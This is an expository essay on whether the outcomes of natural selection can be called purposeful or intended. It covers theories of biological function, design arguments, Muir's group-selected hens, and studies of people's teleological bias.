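# Purpose and optimisation in evolution: whether natural selection's outcomes can be read as intended

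## Natural selection and what "purpose" can mean

In a vertebrate's eye, a lens focuses light onto a sheet of light-sensitive cells, and an iris widens or narrows to control how much light gets in. Biologists explain these parts by what they are for, saying that the lens is there to focus light and the iris to regulate it. Philosophers call this kind of explanation teleology, from the Greek *telos*, an end or goal. It isn't puzzling when applied to a camera, because somebody designed the camera to take pictures. But biologists attribute the eye to natural selection, a process in which nobody planned anything, and they still talk about what the lens is for. This raises the question of whether anyone or anything meant the eye to see and, if not, what it can still mean to say that the eye is for seeing.

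### How natural selection works

Charles Darwin and Alfred Russel Wallace published the idea of natural selection in 1858, and Darwin argued for it at length a year later in *On the Origin of Species*. In one of his examples, retold in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Selection*, some wolves have longer legs than others. The longer-legged wolves run faster, catch more prey and starve less often, so they leave more pups, which tend to have long legs too. Over enough generations, long legs become common.

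The biologist Richard Lewontin reduced the argument to three conditions: individuals in a population differ (variation), offspring resemble their parents in the respects that differ (inheritance), and some variants leave more offspring than others (a difference in reproduction). When all three hold, the population usually changes, but it can instead settle at a stable mixture of two types if each does better the rarer it is. Darwin applied the same process to the eye, which could have begun as a patch of light-sensitive tissue and improved a little at a time over many rounds of selection.

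Some vocabulary is needed to put numbers on this. A genotype is an organism's genetic make-up, or whichever part of it a biologist is studying. A mutation is a change in the genetic material, typically a copying error, and it arises without regard to what the organism needs. Fitness is the expected reproductive success of a genotype or organism in a given environment. The word "expected" matters, since a fast wolf that drowns as a pup had bad luck, and its genotype was still a fit one. Smith, Doulcier and colleagues (2026), in *Why there are so many definitions of fitness in models*, separate absolute fitness, the expected number of surviving offspring, from relative fitness, which compares types with one another. For organisms that reproduce without sex, the rule for the next generation is

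p′ = p × w / w̄

Here p is the share of the population that carries a variant now, p′ is its expected share in the next generation, w is the variant's relative fitness, and w̄ is the population's average relative fitness.

Suppose the variant has a fitness of 1.05 against 1 for everybody else, a 5% advantage, and starts at 1% of the population. The average fitness is then 1.0005, and the variant's share rises from 1% to about 1.05% in one generation. The ratio of carriers to non-carriers grows by 5% every generation, so the variant's share is about 10% after 50 generations, 57% after 100, 94% after 150 and over 99% after 200. Nothing in the population needs information about the eventual outcome at any point in this process.

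The formula gives only the expected share. In a real population, luck also affects who leaves offspring, and the resulting random change in the frequencies of variants is called genetic drift. Drift matters most when a mutation is new and has a single carrier. J. B. S. Haldane, one of the founders of mathematical population genetics, calculated that a new mutation with a small advantage *s* escapes early loss with a probability of roughly 2*s*, if the number of offspring per parent follows the standard random (Poisson) distribution. With a 5% advantage, that probability is about 10%, so about nine in ten such mutations disappear even though they are useful. Those that escape loss take on average 2(ln(*sN*) + 0.577)/*s* generations to spread to everyone in a population of size *N*, which is about 270 generations for a population of 10,000. Smith and colleagues simulated a population of only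 20 in which a variant with a 12.5% advantage kept arising by mutation, and each new copy had about a one-in-four chance of taking over. Drift can also spread a harmful variant to every member of a small population. The vertebrate eye therefore depended on the right mutations both arising and escaping loss by drift.

### Four claims in one sentence

"Evolution designed the eye to see" can carry at least four different claims:

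- an intention: some agent represented seeing beforehand and acted to bring it about, which makes sight an intended outcome;
- a function: seeing is what the eye is for, in the sense that earlier eyes spread because they let their owners see;
- goal pursuit: the organism itself steers towards some state by feedback, registering a gap between that state and the present one and acting to close it;
- a maximum: the outcome has the highest value of some quantity, such as sharpness of vision or fitness, among the alternatives under consideration.

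People easily slide from one of these to another, especially with the maximum claim, because optimisation sounds like something an optimiser does. A soap film shows why this is a mistake. When a bent loop of wire is dipped in soapy water, the film across it settles into a shape with a smaller area than any slightly different surface with the same edge. (Minimising the area is the same as maximising minus the area.) A mathematician can calculate the shape from that fact alone, but the film reaches it only because each patch pulls on its neighbours until the pulls balance. The person who dipped the wire may know no geometry. The small area has no function in the selection sense, because no earlier films left more descendants by having small areas. No part of the film measures the total area and corrects it.

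A marble in a bowl comes to rest at the lowest point for equally simple reasons, but it is a more awkward example because it returns to the bottom when pushed up the side, which looks a bit like steering. The philosopher Ernest Nagel ran into this problem in the 1970s. He defined goal-directed systems by their behaviour, as systems that reach the same end from different starting points and compensate for disturbances on the way. He had to add a further condition to exclude the marble. Okasha (2022), in *Goal Attributions in Biology*, calls that condition somewhat obscure and argues that no purely behavioural definition has managed to exclude the marble while keeping the cases that biologists care about. If he is right, the difference has to lie in the mechanism. A system that steers by feedback has one part that registers the current state and another that acts on the result, and the marble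 has neither.

Saying that an outcome maximises something is also uninformative by itself, because wherever a process comes to rest, somebody can write down a quantity that peaks there. The claim becomes informative only when someone names the quantity in advance and the outcome then fits, as area does for soap films. In biology the obvious candidate is fitness. R. A. Fisher's "fundamental theorem", which equates the increase in a population's mean fitness with the genetic variance in fitness, encouraged the idea that selection maximises fitness over the long run. But population geneticists later showed that mean fitness can go down, as *Evolutionarily stable strategy analysis and its links to demography and genetics* recounts.

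Saying that a system pursues a goal is a stronger claim than saying it reaches a maximum, but it still doesn't imply an intention. A thermostat set to 20 degrees switches the heater on when the room gets colder than that, and the heater runs for longer if a window is open. If someone turns the dial to 18, the same parts hold the room at 18. The engineers and the person at the dial intend the room to be warm, but the thermostat works without any intention of its own. The human body also keeps its temperature steady, by sweating and shivering, though no engineer designed it. In 1943 Norbert Wiener, a founder of cybernetics (the study of control and feedback), and two colleagues proposed treating animals and machines alike in this respect. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Notions in Biology* (1996), they held that purposive behaviour in either meant nothing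 more than "purpose controlled by feed-back". The dial setting may already be a crude representation of a goal, but a thermostat does not anticipate a warm room and choose a way to get one, and an outcome can only be intended by an agent that does something of that sort.

A behaviour's function can also differ from its goal. Freshwater plankton move up and down in the water over the course of a day. The philosopher Larry Wright pointed out in 1973 that the goal of this movement is to keep the surrounding light roughly constant, as experiments with artificial light can show. But the behaviour probably spread because of a benefit that merely correlates with light, such as safety from predators. Wright thought the benefit was oxygen; Okasha corrects the biology and makes the same point. Many things that have a function, such as antlers, cannot pursue a goal at all.

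None of the four claims is open to the old complaint that teleology makes the future cause the past, as if the eye had formed because it was going to see. A plan exists before the thing planned, and an eye's function depends on what earlier eyes did for earlier animals. Feedback responds to a gap that exists now, and the soap film moves under present forces.

### From Plato's craftsman to teleonomy

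The two classic positions on purpose in nature come from the Greek philosophers Plato and Aristotle. In Plato's *Timaeus*, a divine craftsman makes the universe and everything alive in it after an external model, the eternal Forms, so purpose in nature comes from a mind. Aristotle placed purpose inside the organism: an acorn grows into an oak through its own principle of change, without needing a craftsman. Plato's view is a claim about intention, while Aristotle's is closer to goal pursuit, though he had no theory of feedback to explain how an internal purpose could have any effect.

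William Paley, an English clergyman, gave the craftsman view its most influential modern form in *Natural Theology* (1802), which compares organisms to a watch. He inferred intention from function, arguing that the parts of the eye serve sight so well that someone must have meant them to. Before Darwin, no better explanation of adaptation was available. Darwin's theory blocked Paley's inference by offering another way for well-fitted parts to arise. This required showing only that selection could produce an eye, not that it did, because Paley's argument depended on design being the only serious explanation.

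Some of Darwin's allies tried to bring intention back into evolution. Asa Gray, a botanist and Darwin's great defender in the United States, wondered whether natural selection might be a cause that God had instituted, and he was uneasy about how much the theory left to chance. Darwin answered that if God had ordained variation along beneficial lines, natural selection would be redundant. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Darwinism* (2004) adds that studies of domestic and wild populations contradict the idea that most variation follows such lines. Wallace worried instead that the word "selection" suggested that Nature chose between variants on purpose, and he urged Darwin to use Herbert Spencer's "survival of the fittest". Darwin compromised by putting both phrases in a chapter title.

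Still, Darwin did not think he had abolished purpose. In 1874 Gray credited him with bringing teleology back into natural science, and Darwin wrote to him, "What you say about teleology pleases me especially". Commentators have argued ever since over whether he got rid of teleology or rescued it. Much of this dispute looks verbal once intention is distinguished from function, since Darwin made intention unnecessary for explaining the eye and gave function a causal basis. The remaining disagreement is over whether explanations by selection are themselves teleological. The encyclopedia's entry on Darwinism argues that they are, in a robust sense, because a trait's benefit to its bearers is part of what explains why the trait persists. The biologist Michael Ghiselin held that Darwin had replaced teleology with a new way of thinking about adaptation.

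By the middle of the twentieth century, many biologists were avoiding the language of purpose. Colin Pittendrigh complained that they would write that a turtle came ashore and laid its eggs because they were afraid to write that it came ashore to lay them. In 1958 he coined the word "teleonomy" for systems that are directed towards an end, so that biologists could describe the turtle's behaviour without accepting Aristotle's final causes. Some who adopted the word defined it differently, including the evolutionary biologist Ernst Mayr, who tied it to processes guided by an evolved program. In the cybernetic idea behind the word, feedback mechanisms explain how the turtle gets to the beach, and natural selection explains why turtles with such mechanisms exist.

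### The process and its products

Much confusion comes from treating the question of whether the process of evolution has a goal as the same as whether its products, organisms, have goals. Okasha says that Darwinism forces biologists to reject the idea that evolution has a goal, and that this is compatible with goal-directed behaviour in organisms.

Whether a selection process has a goal and whether the organisms it produces have goals are separate questions. A gardener who saves seed from the largest pumpkins every autumn gives the process a goal, but the pumpkins still have none. Wolves seem to be the reverse case. Nobody steered their evolution towards anything, yet a wolf that turns when the deer turns looks very much as if it has the goal of catching the deer.

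It is not obvious how often organisms literally have goals. Mayr counted migration, courtship and even the growth of an embryo as goal-directed. Okasha doubts that these form a single natural category, because knowing how a salamander regrows a limb does not help explain how a salmon finds its home stream. Psychologists have also found that, from an early age, people see intention and purpose where there is none. Biologists' shorthand makes the question harder. A biologist may say that a worker honeybee eats other workers' eggs because she wants the queen's offspring reared instead. Okasha thinks the bee does not really want anything, and that the biologist is using "wants" to describe the function of egg-eating.

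Behaviour that looks planned can come from a simple rule. *Portia* spiders take detours to reach their prey, losing sight of it on the way, and they seem to scan the terrain first as if planning a route, but experiments have shown that they follow a simple rule about horizontal lines in their field of vision. Scrub jays are harder to explain this way. They delay hiding food while other birds are watching and choose spots out of view, and the researchers who studied them argue that only beliefs, desires and memories explain this. Okasha thinks the case for treating goals as an objective feature of an organism is strongest when an inner state represents the goal and helps produce the behaviour. Finding out whether an animal has such a state means studying the mechanism behind its behaviour, because, as with the spider, the behaviour's appearance is weak evidence.

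## Whether evolution can intend its outcomes

The usual argument that evolution intended nothing has four premises:

1. An intended outcome requires a representation of it that exists first and helps to cause it.
2. Mutations do not arise because they would be useful.
3. Selection responds only to differences in reproduction among organisms that already exist.
4. Nothing else in the process represents the outcome either.

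If all four premises are true, nothing in the process intended the eye to see. The fourth premise often goes unstated, but the argument fails without it, because a breeder or a god could supply the representation that mutation and selection lack. Even a sound argument would rule out only agential teleology (purpose that comes from an agent's plan), not natural teleology (purpose without a planner, such as the eye's function).

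The first premise is close to a definition, though not everyone would accept it. The philosopher Daniel Dennett denies that there is a sharp line between really having beliefs and desires and merely behaving as if one had them. For him, it matters only whether treating a system that way is helpful. Evolution seems to meet that test, since biologists often find it helpful to ask what selection would favour. But as Okasha points out about animal minds, a blurred line still leaves clear cases on either side. Evolution looks like a clear case of something without beliefs and desires, because it is hard to name any part of it that represents its outcomes.

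If anything in evolution represents an outcome in advance, it is probably the genome. Some philosophers hold that genes represent the body they help to build, so a tadpole's genes would represent the frog. Okasha calls this controversial, and even if it is true, it does not show that evolution intends its outcomes. Such a representation would guide the growth of one animal, and the lineage acquired it only because earlier animals with similar genes had reproduced. For example, an ancestor with only a bare patch of light-sensitive cells carried no instructions for building a lens.

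### Biased mutation and directed mutation

Biologists call mutations random even though some are more likely than others. In mammals, for example, the DNA letter C changes to T roughly ten times as often when a G follows it, because a common chemical modification makes the C unstable at those places. Calling mutation directed would be a much stronger claim than calling it biased, since it would mean that useful mutations became more common *because* they were useful.

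In 1943, Salvador Luria and Max Delbrück ran the classic test of whether contact with a virus causes bacteria to mutate to resist it. They grew separate cultures of bacteria from a few cells each, spread each culture on a plate covered with a virus that kills such bacteria, and counted the surviving colonies. If contact with the virus prompted the resistance mutations, every cell would have had the same small chance of mutating, and the counts would have been similar across cultures. If the mutations arose earlier, while the cultures were growing, a culture with an early mutation would contain many resistant cells, and most others would contain few or none. In one run of 20 cultures, 11 produced no survivors and one produced 107. By contrast, ten samples from a single culture gave between 13 and 26 survivors each. The mutations had therefore arisen before the bacteria met the virus.

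This test had a gap, because the virus killed vulnerable cells too quickly for them to respond. In 1988 John Cairns and colleagues ran a slower test. They left bacteria that could not digest lactose to starve on plates containing it, and the bacteria seemed to acquire the mutation for digesting lactose more often when it was present. But later experiments found that starving cells also picked up mutations in genes unrelated to lactose. Stress had raised the mutation rate in general, and only the cells that happened to gain the ability to digest lactose grew into visible colonies.

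A better counterexample comes from bacterial immune systems. Many bacteria can cut a piece of DNA out of an invading virus and insert it into their own genome, where it lets them and their descendants recognise and destroy that virus (biologists later adapted this system, CRISPR, into a gene-editing tool). The virus provokes a heritable change that usually helps against that virus, so the second premise is false as a universal rule. The argument can survive with a weaker premise, that no mutation arises because something represented its future benefit. The bacterial system fits this premise because the bacterium is reacting to a virus that has already arrived, with machinery that spread because it had worked before. Nobody has found an exception outside laboratories where people edit genes.

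### Learning without looking ahead

The computer scientist Artem Kaznatcheev compares natural selection to someone in a maze who has only local information. Jeavons (2022), in *The Design of Evolutionary Algorithms*, uses the comparison to correct the picture of evolution walking up a gentle hill. It also illustrates the third premise: selection does not favour a variant that reduces its carriers' offspring now, even if the variant would be valuable in a thousand generations.

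The idea that evolution learns challenges this premise. Learning theory explains how a system that improves by small adjustments can use past experience to do better on new problems. In *How Can Evolution Learn?*, Watson and Szathmáry (2016) argue that recent formal results connect this theory to evolution and might explain how selection produces apparently intelligent designs. They present this as opinion, and the results come largely from mathematical and computer models.

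The mechanism involves the connections through which genes switch one another on and off. In the models, selection changes these connections in whatever direction increases fitness, much as learning in a neural network strengthens or weakens connections to increase reward. The connections between genes affect which variations arise later, so past selection can alter what future selection acts on.

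Watson, in *Could evolution be smarter than we thought?*, gives the example of limbs. Suppose, for illustration, that each extra centimetre on one pair of legs raises an animal's fitness by 1%, while each centimetre of mismatch between front and back legs lowers it by 3%. If the two pairs vary separately, a mutation that adds a centimetre to the front legs lowers fitness by 2%, and selection tends to remove it, even though lengthening both pairs would raise fitness. If front and back legs are already genetically linked, a single mutation lengthens both by a centimetre and raises fitness by 2%. A lineage whose environment has repeatedly favoured taller and then shorter animals may evolve such a link, and afterwards it adapts faster.

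Watson says this process involves no foresight or explicit "thinking ahead". The link between front and back leg length spread because it helped in the past, and it will help again only if the future is similar. If a later environment favours long front legs and short back legs, the link will make that combination harder to evolve.

Human foresight also comes from experience, since a person who expects rain is relying on clouds they have seen before. But that person can imagine getting wet, compare it with carrying an umbrella, and reject getting wet without ever trying it. Selection can compare animals only after they are born. An evolved bias makes some kinds of offspring more likely, but not because of what will happen to them. So the third premise still holds, although "blind" is too strong a word for a process that can accumulate this much information about its past.

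### Breeders and Muir's hens

The argument's conclusion is false for selective breeding. A breeder pictures the outcome beforehand and chooses which organisms reproduce partly on that basis, so selection can be a means to an intended outcome.

Not every result of breeding is intended. Darwin distinguished methodical selection, in which a breeder sets out to change a breed, from unconscious selection, in which people keep their best dogs and breed from them. Over centuries, unconscious selection can transform a breed without anyone having planned the result. Animals choosing mates can also influence evolution without intending its outcome. A peahen may well mentally represent the peacock in front of her, but she surely doesn't represent the tails of his descendants.

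A breeder can also intend a result and fail to get it, because the outcome depends on the rule used to choose which animals reproduce. For example, hens that share a cage peck each other, sometimes to death. Suppose one cage of ten contains a bully who lays 300 eggs a year and nine victims who lay 150 each, while ten peaceful hens in another cage lay 240 each. A breeder who selects the best individual layer will choose the bully, even though her cage produces only 1,650 eggs a year and the other produces 2,400. Selecting the best cage would favour the peaceful hens.

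In *Group selection for adaptation to multiple-hen cages*, Muir (1996) reported an experiment with the second kind of rule, begun in 1982 with White Leghorns. He housed the daughters of each cockerel (a sire family) together in a cage, and kept or rejected each family as a whole. Craig and Muir (1996), in a companion paper on the hens' behaviour, say the aim was higher survival and egg production.

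| Hens in shared cages | Generation 2 | Generation 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths in a year | 68% | 8.8% |
| Average days survived | 169 | 348 |
| Eggs per hen per day | 0.52 | 0.68 |
| Eggs per hen housed | 91 | 237 |

Most of the increase in eggs came from hens living longer, since days survived roughly doubled while the daily laying rate rose by less than a third. By the sixth generation, the selected hens in shared cages died at about the same rate as unselected hens living alone (9.1%).

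This result is impressive, but it is weaker evidence about the *level* of selection than people sometimes think. Muir compared his line with unselected hens in single cages. A cleaner test would also have included a line housed in groups but selected hen by hen. The shared-cage figures also compare different years, so better husbandry could have contributed. The case that selecting individual hens does worse rests partly on the argument that it favours bullies and partly on the record of ordinary breeding. Maijala (1984), in *Importance of genetic progress and of selection experiments in poultry*, found that practical breeding had raised egg yields while the birds' viability had either worsened or stayed the same, so breeders who wanted healthy as well as productive flocks had improved only productivity.

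### A creator who works through selection

Many religious believers accept evolution and think that God intended some or all of its results. On this view, God's relation to evolution is roughly like Muir's relation to his hens, except that God might also have made the hens, the cages and the laws of genetics. If they are right, God, rather than evolution, intended the eye to see, and the fourth premise is false.

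Biology can test some versions of the claim that a creator intended evolution's outcomes. If a creator regularly supplied mutations when organisms needed them, useful mutations would appear more often than expected. Experiments like Luria and Delbrück's might detect that excess, but they found none in the cases they tested. However, mutation rates would look exactly as they do now if a creator had chosen the laws of nature and the starting conditions knowing what would follow, or had steered a few mutations over several billion years. "Random" in biology does not mean that mutations have no deeper cause, and no experiment on bacteria could show that they have none. Because such experiments could not detect a creator acting in either of these ways, people who believe in one cannot claim biology's support.

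Some writers find a kind of support for design in the fact that evolution works at all. In *The Compatibility of Evolution and Design* (2021), the theologian E. V. R. Kojonen argues that evolution has very demanding preconditions, and that design could explain why they hold. Jeavons, a computer scientist, supports this argument with experience from evolutionary algorithms, which are programs that solve problems by mutating and selecting candidate solutions. He notes that these programs generally give good results only after a lot of tuning. Richard Dawkins's well-known demonstration, in which random letters evolve into a line from *Hamlet*, succeeds easily, he explains, because it scores each letter separately, so any wrong letter can be improved on its own. A score for how well the whole phrase worked would often not show which letter to change. Jeavons also cites the "no free lunch" theorem,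 according to which, averaged over every possible way of assigning fitness, no search method that samples without knowing the problem's structure does better than blind search.

It follows that evolution needs a helpful world, but not that somebody arranged the world to be helpful. The theorem's average includes wildly irregular cases that may have no counterpart in nature, and Jeavons grants that people may dispute its relevance for that reason. Programmers also tune their algorithms because they want an answer to a particular problem by a particular date, whereas natural evolution had no set answer to reach. This reply is only partial, since complex life of any kind presumably requires that small changes sometimes lead to improvements. But why the world is like that is a question for physics and philosophy, like the question of why the physical constants permit life, and biologists have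 no special authority on it.

### Mother Nature and the organism as agents

Even biologists who are sure that nobody intended evolution's outcomes still talk about agents. Veit (2021) observes in *Samir Okasha's Philosophy* that popular culture describes "mother nature" as choosing the best traits and discarding the worst. In *Agents and Goals in Evolution* (2018), Okasha distinguishes this way of talking, in which selection is the agent, from talk that treats the evolved organism as the agent. The philosopher Robert A. Wilson explains in a review of the book that Okasha finds the organism version well grounded but thinks the Mother Nature version often goes too far.

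Describing selection as Mother Nature choosing is partly right, because selection sorts variants by their results. In a simple case like Darwin's long-legged wolves, a breeder who wanted faster wolves would have ended up with much the same animals. But a chooser has a standing preference and can be expected to get more of what she prefers. Okasha argues that no general theorem guarantees that selection will increase fitness, so we need evidence in each case to tell whether a trait is the best available.

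The organism version fits better because an organism's traits mostly work together. A cactus has no psychology, but its spines, roots and flowers all contribute to its survival and reproduction, so a biologist can treat it as if it were pursuing those goals. Okasha calls this condition unity of purpose. It sometimes fails, and then a biologist can't make sense of the organism by asking what it is trying to achieve. In the fruit fly *Drosophila pseudoobscura*, some males carry an X chromosome with genes that destroy all the sperm bearing a Y. This benefits the X chromosome but harms the fly, which produces far fewer viable sperm. An ant infected with a liver fluke climbs a blade of grass every evening and clamps itself to the tip, where a sheep may eat it. This helps the fluke, which needs to get inside a sheep.

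Wilson thinks the unity condition is less decisive than it looks. People have many conflicting aims and still count as agents, so unity must come in degrees, and it is unclear how much conflict should lead a biologist to treat a gene rather than the organism as the agent. In red fire ants, workers with one version of a gene called *Gp-9* kill queens that lack it, probably recognising them by smell. A whole ant does the killing, and Wilson sees no obvious reason to stop describing it that way, even though it looks like a gene eliminating its rival.

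The evolutionary biologist Gardner (2019) complains instead that Okasha spends too long on whether organisms fit the description of an agent and not enough on whether the description helps scientists make testable predictions. For instance, a biologist might treat a bird as trying to raise as many chicks as possible, work out how many eggs it should lay when food is scarce, and then count the eggs. Such predictions are a good reason to keep describing organisms as agents, but not to take the description literally, since they can succeed whether or not the bird has any thoughts about how many eggs to lay.

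### Why people over-read purpose

People may see intention in evolution partly because they see purpose nearly everywhere. Children accept statements such as "rivers flow downstream in order to get to the ocean" more readily than adults do. The psychologist Deborah Kelemen has argued that adults never fully lose this habit, but that education teaches them to override it, which takes time and effort.

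Kelemen, Rottman and Seston (2013), in *Professional physical scientists display tenacious teleological tendencies*, tested whether physical scientists accept unwarranted purpose explanations despite their training. The scientists judged explanations true or false, some with unlimited time and others with 3.2 seconds per statement. With the time limit, their accuracy fell by 14 percentage points on unwarranted purpose explanations and by 3 points on ordinary control statements. The researchers also compared the scientists with humanities scholars and found that a scientific career gave no more protection against this error than a long education did.

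Later studies have supported the basic finding. To test whether the habit came from Western religious and philosophical traditions, Rottman and colleagues (2017) ran a version in China with a five-second limit and found drops of 14 and 6 points. Davenport and Coley (2025), in *Means to an end*, again found that people accept more of these explanations when hurried.

What the finding means is much less settled. Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Does speeded decision-making reveal tacit teleological tendencies?*, suspected that hurried people might just accept more false statements of every kind. They compared purpose statements with false controls such as "houses have doorbells in order to make dogs bark". These are the results from their two studies:

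| Share answered correctly | No time limit | 3.2 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Unwarranted purpose statements, online sample | 62% | 45% |
| False controls, online sample | 95% | 86% |
| Unwarranted purpose statements, students | 61% | 40% |
| False controls, students | 95% | 85% |

Time pressure reduced accuracy by more percentage points on the purpose statements than on the false controls. But people varied much more in how they answered the purpose statements, and when Roberts and colleagues measured each drop relative to that variation, the effect was larger for the false controls in both studies. Among people in the online sample who were under no time pressure, accepting and rejecting a purpose explanation both took about 4.4 seconds, although rejecting one should take longer if it means suppressing an instinct.

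This is a serious problem for the idea that hurrying people exposes a hidden belief in purpose. It doesn't affect the simpler observation in the first column of numbers, that people with all the time they wanted still accepted nearly 40% of the unwarranted purpose statements and only about 5% of the other false ones. Given that habit, the strong impression that somebody must have intended the eye is rather poor evidence that anybody did. The habit doesn't show that nobody intended it, since people who see purpose too often will sometimes be right.

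## What a trait is for, and how to test it

A theory of biological function has to explain, without appealing to a designer, why eyes are for seeing but rivers don't flow in order to reach the ocean. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, philosophers usually want such a theory to explain something about the organism, to separate functions from lucky uses (noses hold up glasses, but that isn't what noses are for), and to allow for malfunction, so that a diseased heart still has a function it fails to perform. None of the main theories meets all these requirements without some odd results.

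### Three definitions of function

Selected-effects theories define a trait's function by its history. In 1973 Larry Wright proposed that the function of X is Z if X is there because it does Z, and Z is a consequence of X's being there. Godfrey-Smith (1993), in *Functions*, describes much of the later work as refinement of this idea. The idea needed refining because Wright wanted one definition for both organs and artefacts. The philosopher Christopher Boorse imagined a scientist who notices a leaking gas hose but passes out from the fumes before he can mend it. The leak is still there because it releases gas, and the gas escapes because of the leak, so by Wright's definition the leak's function is to release gas.

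Ruth Millikan and Karen Neander avoided such cases by building natural selection into the definition. On Neander's version, which Birch (2009), in *Teleological Explanation*, quotes, a part of an organism has the function of doing F if:

- parts of the same type did F in the organism's ancestors;
- doing F added to those ancestors' inclusive fitness (their effect on their own reproduction, plus their effects on relatives' reproduction, weighted by relatedness); and
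- this caused selection to favour the genotype that produces the part.

The leak has no function on this definition, because it has no ancestors.

Robert Cummins, in *Functional Analysis* (1975), argued that the whole approach started from assumptions philosophers had never properly defended, including that functions explain why a trait is present. A heart can't pump until it exists, so its pumping can't have produced it (although the pumping of *earlier* hearts could have). On Cummins's causal-role account, functions explain how a system does what it does. His definition, which *Dispositionalism and Dysfunction* sets out, is relative to a system and to an analysis of one of that system's capacities. A part has the function of doing F if it can do F in the system, and if a good explanation of the system's capacity relies partly on that ability. The heart's function in the circulatory system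 is to pump, because physiologists can't explain how the system moves oxygen around the body without mentioning pumping.

On the organisational account, which Mossio and colleagues defended in *An Organizational Account of Biological Functions* (2009), a part has the function of doing F if doing F helps to maintain the organised system it belongs to and that system in turn maintains the part. The account relies on this loop instead of the part's history. The heart, for example, circulates blood, which keeps the body alive, and some of that blood feeds the heart muscle.

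The three accounts give different answers about the same cases:

| Case | Selected effects | Causal role | Organisational |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nose supporting glasses | No function | Function, in an account of how glasses stay on | Usually no function |
| Heart with a hole, unable to sustain life | Has the function, and malfunctions | Lacks the function | Lacks it, on the simplest version |
| Useful trait in its first generation | No function yet | Function | Function, if it helps to maintain its bearer |
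| Feathers that spread for display, later used for flight | Depends on which period of selection counts | Function in flight | Function in flight |

The selected-effects account easily rules out holding up glasses as a function of the nose, because noses evolved long before anyone wore glasses. Cummins has to allow that it is a function relative to the question of how glasses stay on, although he can add that few biologists ask that question. The organisational account has more trouble than it first seems to, because a very short-sighted person without glasses might walk in front of a bus. By holding the glasses up, the nose then helps to keep the body, and so itself, alive. Defenders can reply that glasses are not part of the body's own organisation, but then they need a principled way to draw that boundary.

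The damaged heart is the strongest case for the selected-effects theory. Millikan's *In Defense of Proper Functions* (1989) stresses that an item can have a function it is unable to perform, because the function comes from its history. Cummins denies that a theory of function should account for malfunction, so on his account a heart that can't circulate enough blood lacks that function. His account also lets parts have functions in producing disease or death, which some people regard as a virtue and others as a sign that it is too far removed from biology.

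The selected-effects account looks weakest when a trait first appears. Suppose a mutation gives one bacterium a protein that pumps out an antibiotic, and the bacterium survives while its neighbours die. The pump has no function on Neander's definition, because no ancestor had such a pump. This is more reasonable than it sounds, because the first pump was there by luck, and only its later copies are there because of what such pumps do. Still, some things that are new within a single lifetime seem to have functions, such as antibodies against a disease that no ancestor caught. Justin Garson answers by also counting selection inside the body, where some structures persist at the expense of others because of what they do.

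Feathers are a hard case because the reason for having them can change. They may have spread first because they attracted mates, then become useful for warmth, and only later for flight. Stephen Jay Gould and Elisabeth Vrba coined the word "exaptation" in 1982 for a trait that was selected for one use, or for none, and then co-opted for another. They thought the older word, "pre-adaptation", implied that evolution had been preparing for flight. On a strict reading of selected effects, flight was a lucky benefit of feathers rather than a function until selection began to maintain or reshape them because they helped birds to fly. Peter Godfrey-Smith therefore proposed counting only recent selection, which makes flight a function of a modern bird's wing feathers whatever they did at first. Critics reply, with some justice, that "recent" is vague, but most cases are still clear.

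Feathers also raise a problem for the organisational account. Attracting a mate does not keep the bird alive and may even endanger it, so display feathers help maintain the system only if that system includes the bird's offspring. Marc Artiga and Manolo Martínez argue that extending the account across generations in this way turns it into Wright's.

Many philosophers now accept more than one notion of function. Millikan herself classes exaptations and useful by-products as varieties of Cummins's functions. William Harvey needed only the causal-role notion to work out what the heart does, more than two centuries before Darwin published. But "the eye is there for seeing" is a claim about why eyes exist, which a causal-role function isn't meant to explain.

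Explaining what a trait is for by the effect it was selected for can still be too simple. A colour variant may protect its carriers from predators only while it is rare, so the same trait helps at one time and harms at another. Christie and colleagues argued in 2022 that such complications are common enough to make the standard examples uninteresting. Okasha thinks the problem may be milder if populations usually settle at a stable mixture of variants.

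### Purpose and the shape of a landscape

Cummins had a second, deeper objection. Selection favoured thousands of small changes to limbs and feathers, and perhaps never acted on a difference between having wings and having none. Saying that it favoured wings because they enabled flight wrongly suggests that a winged sparrow once hatched among wingless ones and that its descendants took over. Neander's definition requires that selection favoured the trait itself, so it may fail for wings, eyes and hearts, the usual examples.

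Defenders of selected effects can make a weaker claim. Even if animals with hearts never competed with animals without them, efficient hearts competed with less efficient ones, and that explains why hearts pump well. Birch thinks this gives up too much. He proposes that purpose talk is shorthand for a claim about the population's fitness landscape, a map that gives each genotype a fitness and places similar genotypes close together. "Sparrows have wings for flying" then means that cumulative selection led to wings because genotypes with wings were at a peak, and that they were at a peak because wings enable flight.

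The explanation works like the one for a marble at the bottom of a bowl. We can say why the marble came to rest there without knowing where it started, because almost every starting point leads to the bottom. Cyclohexane, a ring-shaped molecule, could take many shapes, but nearly all of it is in the "chair" shape. Chemists explain this in a similar way, by showing that the chair has the lowest energy, without following any single molecule.

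Birch's proposal makes purpose talk depend on conditions that can fail. The fitness landscape must be fairly smooth and keep its shape for long enough, useful mutations must keep arising, and fitness must not depend too much on which other types are common. If sparrows evolved wings only through a series of lucky accidents, purpose talk about their wings is false, even if the wings are extremely useful to them.

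The proposal also needs a way to identify which of an organism's properties made its genotype fit. The genotypes at a peak produce all of those properties, including by-products. Human blood carries oxygen and is red, for example, but nobody thinks blood is there to be red.

### Selection of and selection for

In 1984 the philosopher Elliott Sober used a child's toy to distinguish selection *of* from selection *for*. The toy is a closed tube containing balls of several sizes and a series of discs, each with smaller holes than the one above. When a child shakes the tube, only the smallest balls reach the bottom. Balls of the same size are also the same colour, and the smallest are green. So there is selection *of* green balls, because they end up at the bottom, but there is selection *for* smallness only, because size determines which balls fit through the holes.

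In the same way, there has been selection *of* hearts that thump, but only because there was selection *for* pumping. The human chin seems to be a by-product, as thumping is. Sober (1996) says in *Evolution and Optimality* that chins don't evolve independently of the structure of the jaw, so selection on jaws could have produced them even if having a chin gave no advantage. The distinction also completes Neander's definition, since a function is an effect that selection was *for*.

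Jerry Fodor, a philosopher of mind, argued that biologists were not entitled to draw this distinction. He set out the argument in 2007 and, with Massimo Piattelli-Palmarini, in *What Darwin Got Wrong* (2010). If two properties always occur together, as pumping and thumping do, the same animals survive whichever property mattered. A breeder could select for one of the two because she has it in mind, but natural selection has no mind. A law of nature connecting one of the properties to success might also settle which one mattered, but Fodor doubted that such laws exist, since what helps an animal depends so much on its circumstances. He concluded that there is no fact about which property selection was for.

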